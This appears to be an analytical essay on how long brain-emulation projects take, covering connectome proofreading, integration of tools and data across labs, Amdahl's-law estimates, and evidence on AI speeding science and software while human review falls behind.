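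For FlyWire, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, explain where the figure of 33 person-years comes from. Proofreaders made 3,013,513 edits. The researchers had timed 29,135 early tasks, and they adjusted the result because later tasks needed only a few edits each and took longer per edit. The average came to 79 seconds, so the total is

3,013,513 × 79 seconds ≈ 66,100 hours ≈ 33 years of 2,000 hours

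Proofreading the map of a whole fly brain took about 28 minutes for each of its 139,255 neurons. The estimate is rough, partly because many scientists proofread and analyzed neurons at the same time. An earlier map of part of a fly's brain, the hemibrain, took 50 person-years to proofread.

Mouse neurons are much larger. According to Schons, proofreading one can take 40 hours or more. Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron in a cubic millimeter of human cortex.

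| Brain | Hours per neuron | Person-years for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, FlyWire's average | 0.47 | 33 |
| Mouse, by hand | 40 | 1.4 million |
| Mouse, 80 times faster | 0.5 | 17,500 |
| Human, at the cortex sample's rate | 3.5 | 150 million |

The human figure is probably far too low. Most long fibers extend beyond a cubic millimeter of tissue, so the reviewers never had to follow them to the end.

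These hours explain why the Wellcome Trust's report estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost far more than imaging it. Even its higher estimate for proofreading, $21 billion, may be too low. That is $300 per neuron, whereas Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, or $70 billion for the whole brain. The Wellcome estimate presumably assumes that proofreading will get faster or cheaper.

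This affects how much PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, would save. An 80-fold cut brings the Wellcome estimate down to roughly the cost of imaging. If the starting figure is $1,000 per neuron, the same cut still leaves $875 million, about three to four times the cost of imaging.

Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. That is about a fifth of the 17,500 person-years in the table, and nobody has tested either figure on a whole mouse brain. Even at 3,700 person-years, finishing in five years would take about 740 full-time proofreaders, more people than now work directly on brain emulation.

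Other software already makes some corrections by itself. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program called NEURD made more than 164,000 edits to the MICrONS map, which had received about 1.05 million edits in total by September 2024. NEURD looks for shapes that real neurons don't have, such as an axon attached to another cell's dendrite, and splits them.

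Deciding when to stop proofreading is an integration problem, though, because it depends on what the map is for. FlyWire's proofreaders concentrated on the thick "backbones" of neurons and left many fine twigs unattached. As a result, only 44.7% of the receiving sides of the detected synapses belong to a proofread neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculate that reaching 50% would mean proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments. At 79 seconds each, that would take almost eight person-years. The work would be worth doing only if a model needed the weak connections, and a proofreader can't know whether it does.

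### How FlyWire used other groups' tools

FlyWire opened to fly researchers in 2019, and the finished map came out in 2024. Hundreds of people from more than 50 laboratories joined, at first mostly proofreading the neurons they wanted to study. Professional teams at Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the rest. Over five years, 33 person-years of work amounts to fewer than seven people working full time, so a larger staff could presumably have finished sooner.

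The Princeton group built partly on other groups' work. Davi Bock's group had released the images in 2018. Other groups supplied the synapse locations and a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases, and the hemibrain provided a starting list of cell types. Dorkenwald and colleagues think this open sharing made the project faster.

Each borrowed part still needed work before it fitted. The Princeton group had realigned Bock's images, but the synapse detector had run on the old alignment, so every synapse was slightly out of place. The researchers computed a transformation from the old coordinates to the new ones and moved all the synapses. They also cut the list from about 244 million predicted synapses to about 130 million by removing duplicates, low-scoring predictions and synapses that belonged to no traced segment.

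The data came with some weaknesses. The synapse detector's developers trained it on three cubes of tissue, each 5 micrometers across, from a single region of the brain. It works less well in some other regions, and sensory neurons are among the cells most affected. Anyone modeling how a fly responds to sugar, as in the earlier example, would need to know this before trusting the connections from its taste neurons.

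The strangest error was a reversal of left and right. Three members of the consortium noticed that certain neurons ran to the wrong side of a structure that is naturally lopsided in flies. The original imaging had mirrored the brain. The team corrected the labels but for technical reasons couldn't flip the underlying images, so the published pictures still show the fly's left on the viewer's left.

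Proofreading could not have revealed the reversal, because a mirror image of a perfectly traced brain is also perfectly traced. Finding it took people who knew fly anatomy. If nobody had noticed, an emulation connected to a virtual body could have turned the wrong way, and its developers might have spent weeks looking for the fault in the model. Dorkenwald and colleagues don't say how long anyone spent on the reversal, the transformation or the filtering.

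### Matching recorded cells to traced neurons

MICrONS is a better guide than FlyWire to what an emulation program would face, because it had recordings of the same mouse's brain activity to fit to its map. FlyWire had no such recordings for its fly. The main MICrONS paper has nearly 100 authors, and the work passed between three sites.

Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston filmed the mouse's neurons in 14 sessions over about a week, while it watched videos. They then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle. Staff there cut the tissue into 27,972 sections over 12 days, working in shifts around the clock so that someone could stop the machine before it ruined several sections in a row. Five automated microscopes took about six months to image the sections. The Allen Institute roughly aligned the images and sent them to Princeton, where researchers refined the alignment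 and traced the neurons.

The recording, cutting and imaging took less than seven months in total. The consortium posted its first account of the dataset in 2021 and published the final paper in April 2025, with proofreading still under way. So most of the time went to other things, which could have included preparing the tissue, writing software, proofreading, analysis or peer review. Bae and colleagues don't give a breakdown.

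They do describe one hand-off in detail. The living brain and the cut tissue have different shapes, so the researchers had to match glowing cells in the films to neurons in the electron-microscope images. Experts first found 2,934 landmarks recognizable in both, mostly cell bodies and branching blood vessels. They used these to compute a transformation between the two sets of images, with an average error of 3.8 micrometers at the landmarks.

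That is close, but neurons in cortex are packed so tightly that the nearest one is sometimes the wrong one. Experts therefore used the transformation as a guide and matched 19,181 recorded signals to 15,439 neurons by hand. Some neurons had more than one signal because they were recorded in several sessions.

The researchers then tried to match the rest automatically with two methods, each of which agreed with the experts in 83 to 84% of cases. Where the two methods gave the same answer, agreement with the experts rose to 89%. Keeping only those matches left 60,091 signals. If the experts are right and the 89% rate holds throughout, about 6,600 of those signals are matched to the wrong neuron. A model fitted to them would attribute the behavior of some neurons to their neighbors.

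The paper gives no hours for the matching, but at a plausible 5 to 20 minutes per signal, matching 19,181 signals would take 0.8 to 3.2 person-years. Proofreading probably took much more labor. Bae and colleagues say that someone working full time can make 400 to 600 edits a week when extending axons, which is the slowest kind of correction. At that rate, the edits that NEURD didn't make would have taken about 30 to 44 person-years. The true figure is lower, perhaps by half, because other kinds of edits are faster.

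A problem during cutting also created an extra hand-off. Staff had to trim the block again and change the knife partway through, which divided the dataset into two parts. Computers aligned and segmented the parts separately, and the researchers later fitted them together so that people could follow fibers across the gap. All the proofreading has been in the larger part, which contains 65% of the sections, but an emulation would need both parts.

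### One experiment in many laboratories

The IBL spent much of its first few years on integration before it produced its main result. Its founding paper, *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (2017), proposed that laboratories share their protocols, data and analyses, and that they all study how mice make one kind of decision. A mouse sees a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turns a small wheel to center it.

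Dunaief's *Power of 3* described the project as it began, with 21 lead scientists who were hiring 21 postdoctoral researchers. The funders set two milestones for the first two years, neither of which required a discovery about the brain. The scientists had to build a system for sharing data as they collected it, and they had to get mice in 11 laboratories to behave as similarly as possible.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) followed. It combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, made with 699 insertions of a thin electrode probe. The work linked at least four kinds of tool: software to sort the electrical signals into individual neurons, software to track the mouse's body in video, a microscope to locate each probe's path through the brain, and a standard atlas to name the regions. Laboratories sent their data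 to a central server, which processed it all in the same way. Sorting produced 621,733 units, many of them mixtures of several neurons, and quality checks left 75,708 that were clearly single neurons.

#### What went wrong between laboratories

In *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, the IBL compared 140 mice in seven laboratories with identical equipment and found that trained animals behaved much the same in all of them. But training took from 3 to 59 days, as *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents* points out. That commentary suggests the variation may come from differences in how laboratories handled the animals, which the shared protocol didn't cover.

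The recordings caused more trouble. Anne Churchland, one of the founders, describes in The Transmitter's *Reproducibility is a team sport* how the laboratories tested themselves by aiming a probe at the same spot in every mouse. Some of the 121 insertions missed the target completely, because mouse brains differ in size and experimenters had moved the probe slightly to avoid blood vessels. These adjustments were sensible, but they meant that some data labeled as coming from one region came from another. After the team removed the bad insertions, software could not identify which laboratory had made a recording.

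Software also broke when it moved between laboratories. *The Science of Team Science* (Simons Foundation, 2026) reports that widely used programs didn't work on all of the IBL's recordings, and that the failures appeared only when engineers ran the programs on a large scale. The engineers had to assemble test data that covered the full variety of recordings, then build programs in blocks that they could test separately. This work, which people hope to do once per hand-off, was a substantial development project at the IBL.

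The team wrote dozens of automatic checks, but these missed an error that dropped a few milliseconds of data every second. Someone found it by looking at the data. A stream that loses 3 milliseconds a second is nearly 11 seconds out of step with the others after an hour, and mice in this task often respond in well under a second. The Simons Foundation says unnoticed mistakes like this can set a project back by weeks.

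Sharing data doesn't guarantee that researchers will reach the same conclusions either. *Open Data In Neurophysiology* notes that analyzing the same IBL recordings in different ways can change an experiment's result and how people interpret it.

#### Who did the work

The IBL started with three research software engineers and later had about nine. They maintained its data systems and made its tools usable in every laboratory. The IBL Core Engineering Team now does similar work for smaller projects. Hannah Bayer, the IBL's former executive director, said neuroscientists usually write their own scripts, which doesn't work when 10 or 11 laboratories are collecting data together.

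The scientists also did a lot of integration. They reviewed one another's code, sat on working groups and voted on proposals. Churchland told Dunaief that the IBL was taking up between a quarter and a third of her time. That may be the closest thing to a direct measurement of integration time in any of these projects, but it describes one person at the very start and covers everything she did for the IBL, including research and dealing with a funder.

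### When people disagree about the goal

The IBL's founders agreed on one task before they built anything. Kenneth Harris, who led its data work, told Dunaief that this made sharing easier than it usually is in neuroscience. The Human Brain Project began with a much broader aim. Its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* quotes the project's 2012 plan to drive "integration between data and knowledge from different disciplines" and lay the technical foundations for a new kind of brain research. The project ran for ten years from 2013 and involved more than 500 scientists, clinicians and engineers, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*.

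More than 800 neuroscientists objected to the plan in a letter that reached the European Commission in July 2014, according to Science|Business' *Rethink for Human Brain Project as it enters the final phase*. They criticized the project's scope and management, and some feared that it would take money from other neuroscience. Haueis and Slaby describe two more sources of the dispute. The project's leaders had left experimental work on cognition out of the core project, and they emphasized computing infrastructure so heavily that people questioned how much the project was about the brain.

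The Human Brain Project (2015) listed its response in slides for its funders. Its board had a new president by September 2014 and started a mediation process the next month. The mediators recommended changes to the management and a stronger role for cognitive neuroscience. The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* reported that a separate panel of reviewers asked for more collaboration among the subprojects and gave the leaders until June 2015 to make improvements.

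For about two of the project's ten years, its direction was either in dispute or being changed. Hundreds of researchers kept working during that time, so this didn't amount to a two-year delay. But a team connecting tools can waste a lot of effort if the list of tools changes.

Some researchers had little use for the connections the project built. Aicardi and Mahfoud, who observed the project and interviewed its staff, found scientists assembling their own sets of tools out of convenience and necessity. The official systems sometimes interfered with how people already worked together. *A research infrastructure almost no one wanted* argues that building the infrastructure disrupted the research it was meant to help.

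Others judge the result more favorably. The expert report that EBRAINS describes credits the project with leading digital brain atlases and simulation platforms. The Conversation's *Building better brain collaboration online* explains that the project's shared computing and storage became a permanent service intended to outlast it. Both views could be right. People who adopt a shared system may have to do extra work years before anyone benefits, and counting the file converters a common format would save leaves out that work.

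OpenWorm's volunteers started in 2011 and combined a model of the C. elegans nervous system with a simulation of the worm's muscles and body. They agreed on what they wanted to build but couldn't commission the data they needed. Biologists had published the worm's wiring in 1986, so the volunteers didn't have to wait for proofreaders to correct a new map, but they still have no faithful emulation.

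OpenWorm is a useful warning against treating a finished connectome as most of the job. We can't tell from it how much integration slowed the project, because the volunteers also lacked recordings. A freely moving worm is hard to record. According to Schons, its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons under those conditions. A better-connected team might have persuaded someone to collect more useful data, but the worm's movement would still have made the data hard to collect.

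### Studies of research teams

Five projects are too few to separate the effect of coordination from that of other factors. In *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded in 1998 and 1999. Projects that involved more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, but projects that involved more disciplines did about as well as the rest.

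Their second study, *Coordination Costs and Project Outcomes in Multi-University Collaborations* (2007), covered 491 projects. Projects with more universities again reported fewer outcomes, even after Cummings and Kiesler controlled for project size. These projects also used fewer methods of coordination, which statistically explained the difference in outcomes.

These results favor putting an emulation program's specialists in one institution, as Schons proposes with his "brain fab". Biologists and programmers seem able to work together when they share an employer. But both studies are about 20 years old, and neither was an experiment, so the pattern may arise because harder problems attract more universities and also produce fewer results. Cummings and Kiesler measured activities and outcomes rather than hours, so their findings cannot give the share of a program's time that goes into integration.

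If their explanation is right and multi-university projects suffer because they coordinate too little, then a project with serious integration problems may spend very little time on integration. The problems would show up instead as repeated experiments or data that nobody can use. The share of time spent on integration would then understate how much time better integration could save.

*Organizing research at scale* (2026), a set of reflections on leading large biology collaborations, also describes how friction grows as teams expand, and recommends simple rules of conduct. The IBL's experience suggests that a project can overcome much of this friction if it funds coordination. Its laboratories were spread across Europe and the United States, the arrangement that did worst in Cummings and Kiesler's data, but it had central engineers and formal ways of making decisions.

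### A rough estimate of the share

The IBL's staff numbers give a rough estimate of how much time went into integration. If all 21 lead scientists gave the project a quarter to a third of their time, as Churchland did, they were equivalent to five to seven full-time people. Adding the 21 postdoctoral researchers and nine engineers brings the total to 35 to 37. If the engineers worked only on integration and nobody else worked on it, integration took about a quarter of the staff's time.

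Both assumptions are wrong, and they bias the estimate in opposite directions. Engineers also built things other than connections between tools, while scientists spent many hours checking and standardizing. The calculation also leaves out students and technicians, and it mixes the initial staff with engineers hired later. A quarter is still a reasonable first guess for a project whose main difficulty was getting laboratories to produce compatible data, but the true share could easily be 15% or 50%.

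Integration is currently a smaller share of the labor in a mapping project because proofreading takes so much time. Suppose a project uses 30 person-years for proofreading, 5 for integration and 15 for everything else. Integration is then 10% of the labor. If software cuts proofreading by a factor of 80 and nothing else changes, the total falls from 50 person-years to about 20. Integration still takes 5 person-years, but its share rises to about 25%.

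The share of labor spent on integration can be a poor guide to how much it delays a project. While an IBL engineer repaired software, other people could keep training mice, so a week of repairs didn't necessarily add a week to the project. But a decision that takes an hour can hold up a microscope for days. None of the five projects has published figures that would distinguish these cases.

A central server like the IBL's could fairly easily record when each output was ready, when someone approved it and when the next tool started. Suppose a segmentation is ready on day 0, someone approves it on day 9 after six hours of work, and the modelers start using it on day 10. A timesheet would show six hours of integration, whereas the server would show a ten-day gap. The program would also have to note what else the modelers were waiting for. If they also needed a recording that didn't arrive until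 day 30, approving the segmentation sooner would have saved no time.

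## How much faster a program can go while people integrate the tools

Without such logs, any figure for the time a whole program spends on integration is a guess. But Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to trading firms, gives the effect of each guess on the finishing date. As a formula, it is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is how many times faster the whole program becomes, p is the fraction of the original time spent on work the tools can speed up, and s is how many times faster they do that work. The remaining fraction of the time, 1 − p, is unchanged, so S could not exceed 1/(1 − p) even if the tools worked instantly.

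### A 40-year program

Suppose a human emulation would take 40 years without extra help from AI, which is close to the earliest of Schons's conservative dates. Integration takes 10 of those years, physical work takes 12, and the other 18 go into work that tools can speed up, such as tracing neurons and fitting models.

These numbers are assumptions. Ten years is a quarter of the program, like the rough estimate from the IBL's staff numbers, though that estimate was a share of labor rather than of elapsed time. Twelve years is within the 9 to 18 that 36 experiments in a row might take. The remaining 18 years are probably too many, because a real program also has to raise money and train people.

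If the tools become ten times faster, p is 18/40, or 0.45, and

S = 1 / (0.55 + 0.045) ≈ 1.68

The program then takes 23.8 years, a saving of 16.2 years. Tools that worked instantly would save 18 years, so in this example better tools alone can't save two decades.

If people also do the integration in half the time, the program takes 18.8 years and saves 21.2. If integration takes no time at all, it takes 13.8 years and saves 26.2. By comparison, making the tools a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only another 1.6 years.

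The result depends heavily on the shares. The IBL estimate could easily be 15% or 50%, which would be 6 or 20 years of a 40-year program. In the table, the tools are always ten times faster, and the last three columns give the years saved.

| Integration, physical and tool work (years) | Integration at today's pace | Integration twice as fast | No integration time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 22 | 19.8 | 22.8 | 25.8 |
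| 10, 12, 18 | 16.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 |
| 20, 12, 8 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| 10, 20, 10 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 19.0 |

If the physical work takes 12 years, people working at today's pace can save two decades only if integration takes less than about 5.8 years. If they learn to work twice as fast, integration can take up to 13 years. If the physical work takes 20 years, even eliminating integration would save slightly less than two decades.

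Saving decades is much easier when the baseline is later. Schons's latest conservative date is about 70 years away. With the same proportions as in the first example, a 70-year program would save 28 years while people kept integrating tools as they do now. Any program that would otherwise take more than about 49 years would save at least 20. A program due to finish by Schons's optimistic date, a little over 20 years away, would save only about nine.

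### More results to integrate

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. But when a tool gets faster, people tend to use it more. If segmenting a brain took a day, a team might do it every week with slightly different settings, and the modelers would have to decide each time whether to refit their model. A program might also add tools, and going from 10 to 20 would raise the number of pairs of outputs that could conflict from 45 to 190.

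If faster tools doubled the integration work in the first example, that work would take 20 years instead of 10, and the program would save only 6.2 years. If the work grew by a factor of 2.6, the program would save nothing.

Delays can also grow much faster than the work does. In the simplest model of a queue, results arrive at random, and one person reviews them at an average rate of μ a week. If λ results arrive each week, the average time from a result's arrival to the end of its review is

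1 / (μ − λ) weeks

A reviewer who can handle 10 results a week and receives 5 returns each one in about a day and a half. With 9 a week, each one takes a week, and with 9.5 it takes two weeks. At 10 or more, the queue keeps growing. So someone who easily keeps up today could fall further and further behind if the tools became twice as fast.

Materials science has an example of a fast tool between slow steps. *Agentic Discovery* (Pauloski, Chard and Foster, 2025) describes MOFA, a system that designs and screens porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide. It can identify thousands of stable candidates an hour. But chemists still have to make and test the materials, other specialists improve the simulations, and people carry the results from each step to the next. Pauloski and colleagues say this causes considerable delay, so that the benefits of fast screening are "poorly realized". They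 don't measure the delay, and they may be inclined to emphasize it because they want AI agents to replace much of this human work. Some of the delay must also come from the chemistry. If a laboratory could make and test ten materials a week, 2,000 candidates would keep it busy for almost four years, even if it received the list immediately.

A program doesn't have to use everything its tools can produce. It could segment the brain once a year and leave the computers idle in between. That would limit the integration work, but some of the segmentations it skipped might have been worth having.

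### Overlapping stages

Adding up the years also assumes that only one kind of work happens at a time. In practice, people can integrate one batch of data while a microscope collects the next.

Suppose all 10 years of integration fit inside the 12 years of physical work. The program then takes 30 years before any speedup. Tools that are ten times faster cut that to 13.8 years, which saves the same 16.2 years as before. Speeding up the integrators would save nothing more, because the physical work would still take 12 years.

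Now suppose the integration overlaps with the tool work instead, so people settle the problems in one set of traced neurons while the software traces the next. The program again takes 30 years at first, and integration doesn't delay it. When the tools become ten times faster, the tool work takes only 1.8 years, but integration still takes 10. The program then takes 22 years, only 8 fewer than before.

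So overlap could make integration matter either less or more than the simple sum suggests. If it matters more, a study of the program as it runs today would find that integration causes no delay, but integration would become the main delay once the tools got faster.

### Weak links and O-rings

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies. In "weak link" models, such as Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model of AI and growth, tasks are complements, so doing much more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) build on this work in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, explaining that when tasks are complements, even fully automating some of them raises output by only a limited amount.

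They apply the idea to software, where developers turn lines of code into larger and larger units until they have a finished product. At each stage, the output of the previous stage combines with new effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and the effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

G = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier one. If θ is 0.45, a 1% increase in the earlier output raises the later output by about 0.45%. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can replace the other. When σ is close to zero, extra code is useless without extra effort. When it is 1 or more, unlimited code would give unlimited output.

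If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and this formula becomes Amdahl's law with θ in place of p and A in place of s. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25 from their data on developers, which means a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law implies.

If that estimate applied to the 40-year program, tools ten times faster would speed it up by a factor of only 1.22, rather than 1.68, and the program would take about 33 years instead of 40. Tools only twice as fast would already provide most of that gain, speeding the program up by a factor of 1.18.

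The two results differ partly because they treat people's time differently. Under Amdahl's law, the whole program moves on as soon as the tools finish, while the software model keeps the effort at each later stage fixed. Fixed effort would suit a program whose specialists can't do one another's jobs. For example, an engineer who no longer has to correct traced neurons may not be much help with a conflict about physiology. But Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers shift their effort in practice. Over several decades, a program could also retrain people or hire different ones.

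Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply a related idea, Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, to automation. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. It treats the quality of the final product as the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin a lot of good work. Gans and Goldfarb add that when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others.

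This can make a tool worth using even when it is worse than a person. Suppose a scientist spends half the week matching cells and half judging conflicts, and gets each right 70% of the time. Both are right 49% of the time. Software then takes over the matching and gets only 65% of it right, but the scientist spends the whole week on conflicts and gets 85% of them right. Both are now right 55% of the time.

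That is a decent argument for keeping people on the hard conflicts and giving tools the rest, but it depends on the scientist getting more time for each conflict. If the software also produces twice as many conflicts, the scientist has no extra time for each one.

### What scientists report

If these models are right, work should be piling up at the steps AI doesn't speed up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, looked for this partly by surveying scientists. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and that they put most of that time back into research.

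Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. About 44% said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

This is roughly what Amdahl's law would predict, but it doesn't show that people are the slow step. A hypothesis can go untested because nobody has had time to look at it, or because the laboratory has no free microscope. A shortage of microscopes is at least as consistent with experiments setting the pace as with integration setting it. Most of the scientists also didn't report a growing backlog.

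A backlog matters only if the ideas in it are worth testing. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study hadn't assessed the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users.

The survey's results on checking are more relevant to integration. According to Hall, 89% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. Checking therefore uses up some of the gain, but for just over half of these scientists it uses a quarter or less.

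In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use OpenAI's ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the answer after about a third of requests, for example by asking for a correction or a check. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may also have checked other answers in ways the messages don't show, such as by reading them carefully.

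Google DeepMind also expects checking to become a bigger problem. Its *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Saving seven hours a week is useful, but it is far from doubling anyone's speed. If the integrators in the 40-year program each saved seven hours of a 40-hour week, 10 years of integration would take 8.25 years. Together with tools ten times faster, that would shorten the program by 18 years.

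### What happened in software companies

Software developers leave a detailed record of their work, so researchers don't have to rely on self-reports. Demirer and colleagues combined more than 100,000 developers' public activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of the AI tools they used. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

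They first measured commits, the bundles of changes developers record as they work. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller at the later stages.

| Measure | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
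|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before adding it to the product. The drop from 2.5 to 1.5 comes just after pull requests, the last stage that directly involves AI in the researchers' model. Even the most independent agents they studied submit pull requests but don't manage projects or releases. The larger drop, from lines of code to files, is harder to interpret because AI may write longer code to do the same job.

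The small increase in releases doesn't prove that human effort was the limit. Developers may put more into each release, or have no reason to release more often. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Part of the bottleneck may therefore be a shortage of interested users, which wouldn't apply to a brain-emulation program.

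*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the human step directly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed, and gave them a year to do it. The researchers obtained records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI caused only part of this rise, and the researchers' main estimate is that it multiplied output by about 1.5. Developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request got longer.

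The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. At first a queue built up, as the models predict. Before the increase, about one in ten of the pull requests that people reviewed with written comments took more than 63 hours from first commit to completion. At the peak, one in ten took more than 114 hours.

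Then the overall delays shrank again, but mainly because people reviewed less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI systems were reviewing about 84% of pull requests.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much careful reviewing people did. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and the share that people commented on fell by about half, so people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each did only slightly more careful reviewing, even though the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

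Surprisingly little seems to have gone wrong. The share of pull requests meant to undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain.

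This was one company, with generous AI budgets and a boss who wanted more pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organizations and found a weaker version of this pattern. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, although the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Among people they call "fleet operators", presumably those running many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, to below 30% across the full set of projects.

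### How much of this applies to neuroscience

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, the field where AI is most advanced. Some parts of brain emulation resemble software development, though. For example, a team can test a new version of its segmentation software against the old one and switch back if the new one is worse. Physical work is different. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate mostly chemistry experiments, and that experiments involving animals are much harder to automate.

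The survey includes experimental scientists but doesn't report separately on neuroscience. The nearest category is health and life sciences, whose scientists spent the largest share of their saved time on checking, according to Gamble. In those fields, checking an AI's prediction can mean running an experiment. In brain emulation, someone can check a traced neuron by looking at the images again, but checking an inferred synapse strength may require recording from another animal.

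That means the categories in the 40-year example overlap more than they appear to. If 4 of the 10 years of integration are spent waiting for experiments that settle conflicts, then people who work twice as fast save 3 years instead of 5, and the total saving falls from 21.2 years to 19.2.

The result from He and colleagues on undone changes is the hardest to apply. Developers often discover a fault within days, because the program crashes or a customer complains. The merged neuron in the fly example stayed hidden until a later test, so nobody would have known to undo the error before then.

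Suppose 2% of a program's results contain a serious error, and researchers find one in ten of those errors within a month. Out of 1,000 results, they find two errors. If they then check less carefully and the error rate doubles, they find four. The difference could easily be chance, so they might conclude that checking less carefully had done no harm.

Adding reviewers would also be harder for an emulation program than for the software company, whose pool of reviewers grew by half in about a year. Most developers can review code, but brain emulation has few specialists, and they take years to train. Older tools could also be a problem. At the same company, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. A program that runs for 40 years will have a lot of old code, some of it from other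 laboratories.

But a 40-year program has much more time to adapt than a company with a one-year target. It could train integrators, write better tests and replace its oldest software. The software data also end in spring 2026, and newer AI may be much better at checking.

People at the software company doubled their output within a year, partly by giving up careful review of most of what they produced. If integrators checked everything as carefully as before and sped up only as much as the company's careful reviewing did, about 11% per person, the 40-year program would save about 17 years. To save 21 years, they would need to find much better ways of checking or check less.

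## How well AI agents now integrate scientific work

A program could check more without hiring more people by giving AI agents some of the checking, along with the rest of the integration work. Several groups have built agent systems that choose tools, pass results between them and decide what to run next. They have tested these systems mostly on computing tasks, and they usually measure the quality of the results rather than the human time saved.

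### A coordinator with specialists

Scientists who use many separate AI tools become the "central dispatcher" among them, according to *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The scientists choose the tools, prepare the inputs, investigate failures, reconcile conflicting outputs and decide what each result means for the next step. Zheng and colleagues built a system called SCION to take over much of this work.

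SCION first turns a scientist's goal into a Research Execution Plan, which lists the project's stages, how they depend on each other, the tools and files each one needs, and what to do if one fails. A coordinating agent then assigns the work to specialist agents, which might read the literature, design experiments or run software, for example. At checkpoints, the system tests whether the next tool can use an output and whether the output meets the rules of the field. If it fails either test, SCION can go back a stage, abandon that line of work or give it to another agent.

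In the fly example, such a plan could require rechecking the segmentation whenever a neuron fires in the model but not in the animal, before any software adjusts the model's weights. That might have kept the fitting routine from hiding the merged neuron.

The coordinator keeps only the goal, the main decisions and short summaries. The specialists handle the error messages and failed attempts, which would otherwise fill the coordinator's working memory. A summary may omit a detail, such as a missing tissue section, that would later explain a conflict. SCION keeps the full history in an archive, but an agent still has to determine when to search it.

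Zheng and colleagues tested SCION on ResearchClawBench, a set of research tasks based on real papers in ten fields. The agents get data and related literature, and have to analyze the data and write a report. The researchers added SCION's parts one at a time and kept the underlying AI models the same.

| Configuration | Average of ten fields | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 22.39 | 17.25 |
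| With a coordinator and workers | 23.57 | 20.68 |
| With memory as well | 25.45 | 21.12 |
| Full system, best round in each field | 29.22 | 27.64 |

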